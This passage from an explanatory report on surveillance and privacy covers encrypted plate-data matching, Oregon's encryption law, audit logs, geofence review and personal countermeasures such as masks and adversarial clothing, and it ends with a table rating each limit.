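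With three servers and 150,000 records, this took 10.5 minutes, compared with almost two hours for an earlier version. A related method finds everyone within three calls of a suspect. It produced 27,000 encrypted numbers (30 contacts at each of three steps) in under two minutes, and the agencies can then compare that list with others without reading it. Both methods are therefore fast enough for an investigation that lasts days.

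The method works best for crimes with several known scenes. The Midlothian robbery had only one, so there was no second list to compare, and the agencies would have had to decrypt the entries for all 19 users or none. The method also fails if the agencies collude. Above all, the phone companies still have readable records, so an agency that can demand those has little reason to accept a slower method with more supervision. Both designs were research prototypes, and neither publication reports that a police force has adopted one.

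The protection an encryption requirement provides can depend on how the law words it. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) requires vendor contracts to specify end-to-end encryption of license plate data but does not define the term, and contracts signed earlier can run until renewal. The Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to A-Engrossed Senate Bill 1516* (2026) would have defined it as encryption that only the data's owner, in practice the police agency, could decrypt or let others decrypt. KLCC (2026) reports that Senator Floyd Prozanski also wanted a more specific definition than the committee passed.

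Flock Safety advertises encryption in transit and at rest, which protects data from thieves but lets a company that holds the keys read it. If only the police agency held the keys, the vendor could not match hotlists or run searches on its own servers without them. The agency could still search its own records as freely as before.

Educated Guesswork's *Privacy for license plates* proposes, as a thought experiment, electronic plates whose numbers change every day or two. Only a government key could connect one number with the next, and officials would log each use of it. The author does not expect any state to adopt this. One obstacle is cost, and another is that California would need about 12 characters per plate to avoid duplicates. Current plate readers also record color, dents and bumper stickers, so they could often recognize a car whose number had changed.

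### Logs and automated review

An audit log does not directly prevent misuse, but it makes an officer who searches without a reason more likely to be caught. Oregon now requires vendors to supply monthly audits that list each search with the user's identifier, the time and the stated purpose. Agencies must publish them within two days. Publication matters because, as the organizer Ky Fireside told Nanguneri, campaigners learned of misuse through the public's own checks, not from internal affairs.

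Software can review far more searches than people can. According to the San Jose lawsuit, officials across California searched that city's plate database nearly 2.5 million times in the last six months of 2025, or about 13,600 times a day. If a program flagged 0.07% of them, the share that Atlanta's audit picked out, reviewers would have a manageable ten or so a day to examine. But the program would still miss an officer who searches once and enters a plausible reason.

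Review can also happen before a search. *The Problem of Dynamic Spatial Sampling and Geofence Surveillance* (2026) proposes that judges use anonymous maps of phone density to estimate how many people a geofence would include. A judge could then see how many fewer people a smaller circle would include. Halving the radius cuts the area to a quarter. In Midlothian, halving it to 75 meters might have left out much of the church, but it might also have missed the robber's approach. The method depends on a company being willing and able to provide the density map.

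Secret court orders are harder to audit because the public cannot see them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues) proposes using cryptography to let courts show, without revealing the target, that surveillance followed the rules. In 2018, MIT News reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges.

### What individuals can do

Refusing location permission to apps is probably the most useful step for an ordinary phone owner. Apple's prompt may be one reason Atlas could find far fewer iPhones than Android phones, though other differences between the phones and their users may contribute. But settings can be hard to find. According to Resch, Google employees acknowledged that turning off Location History was "difficult enough that people won't figure it out".

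An account left logged in on an old phone can mislead police. Arizona police jailed Jorge Molina for six days on suspicion of murder after data from a geofence warrant placed his Google account near a shooting. His mother's former boyfriend had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still logged in to the account.

Leaving a phone at home prevents tracking through the phone, but not through plate readers or face recognition. Covering a license plate is illegal in most places and makes the car more conspicuous. Unusual behavior can also attract attention, as in Xinjiang, where a police app flagged people who had stopped using a smartphone.

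Masks once worked fairly well against face recognition. In July 2020, NIST found that the best existing programs failed to match between 5% and 50% of faces with digitally added masks. By December, the best newer programs failed on only 2.4% to 5%, because developers had begun to train on masked faces. Masks also leave a person's clothes and gait visible.

Some researchers have printed patterns on clothing that stop software from detecting the wearer. They repeatedly adjust each pattern until a particular model's confidence score for "person" falls below its detection threshold. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020) reported that a shirt hid its wearer from a detector called YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames in physical tests. That would not stop a camera that takes many pictures, because one detection may be enough. If the frames were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all of ten would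 be about 0.4% (0.57¹⁰). Real frames are not independent, so the true chance is higher.

YOLOv2 dates from 2016, and a pattern made to fool one model usually works less well on others, so the shirt is poor evidence about the detectors and vision-language models in use in 2026. A wearer also cannot know which software a camera uses, or whether its owner will later run a better model on the stored video.

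The evidence is better for an ordinary change of clothes, which sharply reduced body matching in tests of Gu and colleagues' method. The change has to happen off camera, or it can draw attention to the wearer, as it did in the Baltimore homicide.

The table rates how much each limit hinders each step when the limit works as designed. The ratings apply only to the data that each limit covers, so they don't count copies held elsewhere.

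| Limit | Collecting | Storing | Searching | Linking | Drawing conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device storage | None | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Deleting nonmatches at the camera | None | Strong | Strong, except for hotlists | Strong | Strong |
| One pixel per person | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Removing names and coarsening | None | None | None | Partial | Weak |
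| Differential privacy | None | None | Strong for outsiders | Strong for outsiders | Strong for outsiders, except about groups |
| Encrypted hotlist matching | None | Strong | Strong, except for hotlists | Strong | Strong |
| Split-key access | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Audit logs and automated review | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| Phone settings | Partial | None | None | Partial | Partial |
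| Masks and altered clothing | None | None | Weak | Partial | Weak |
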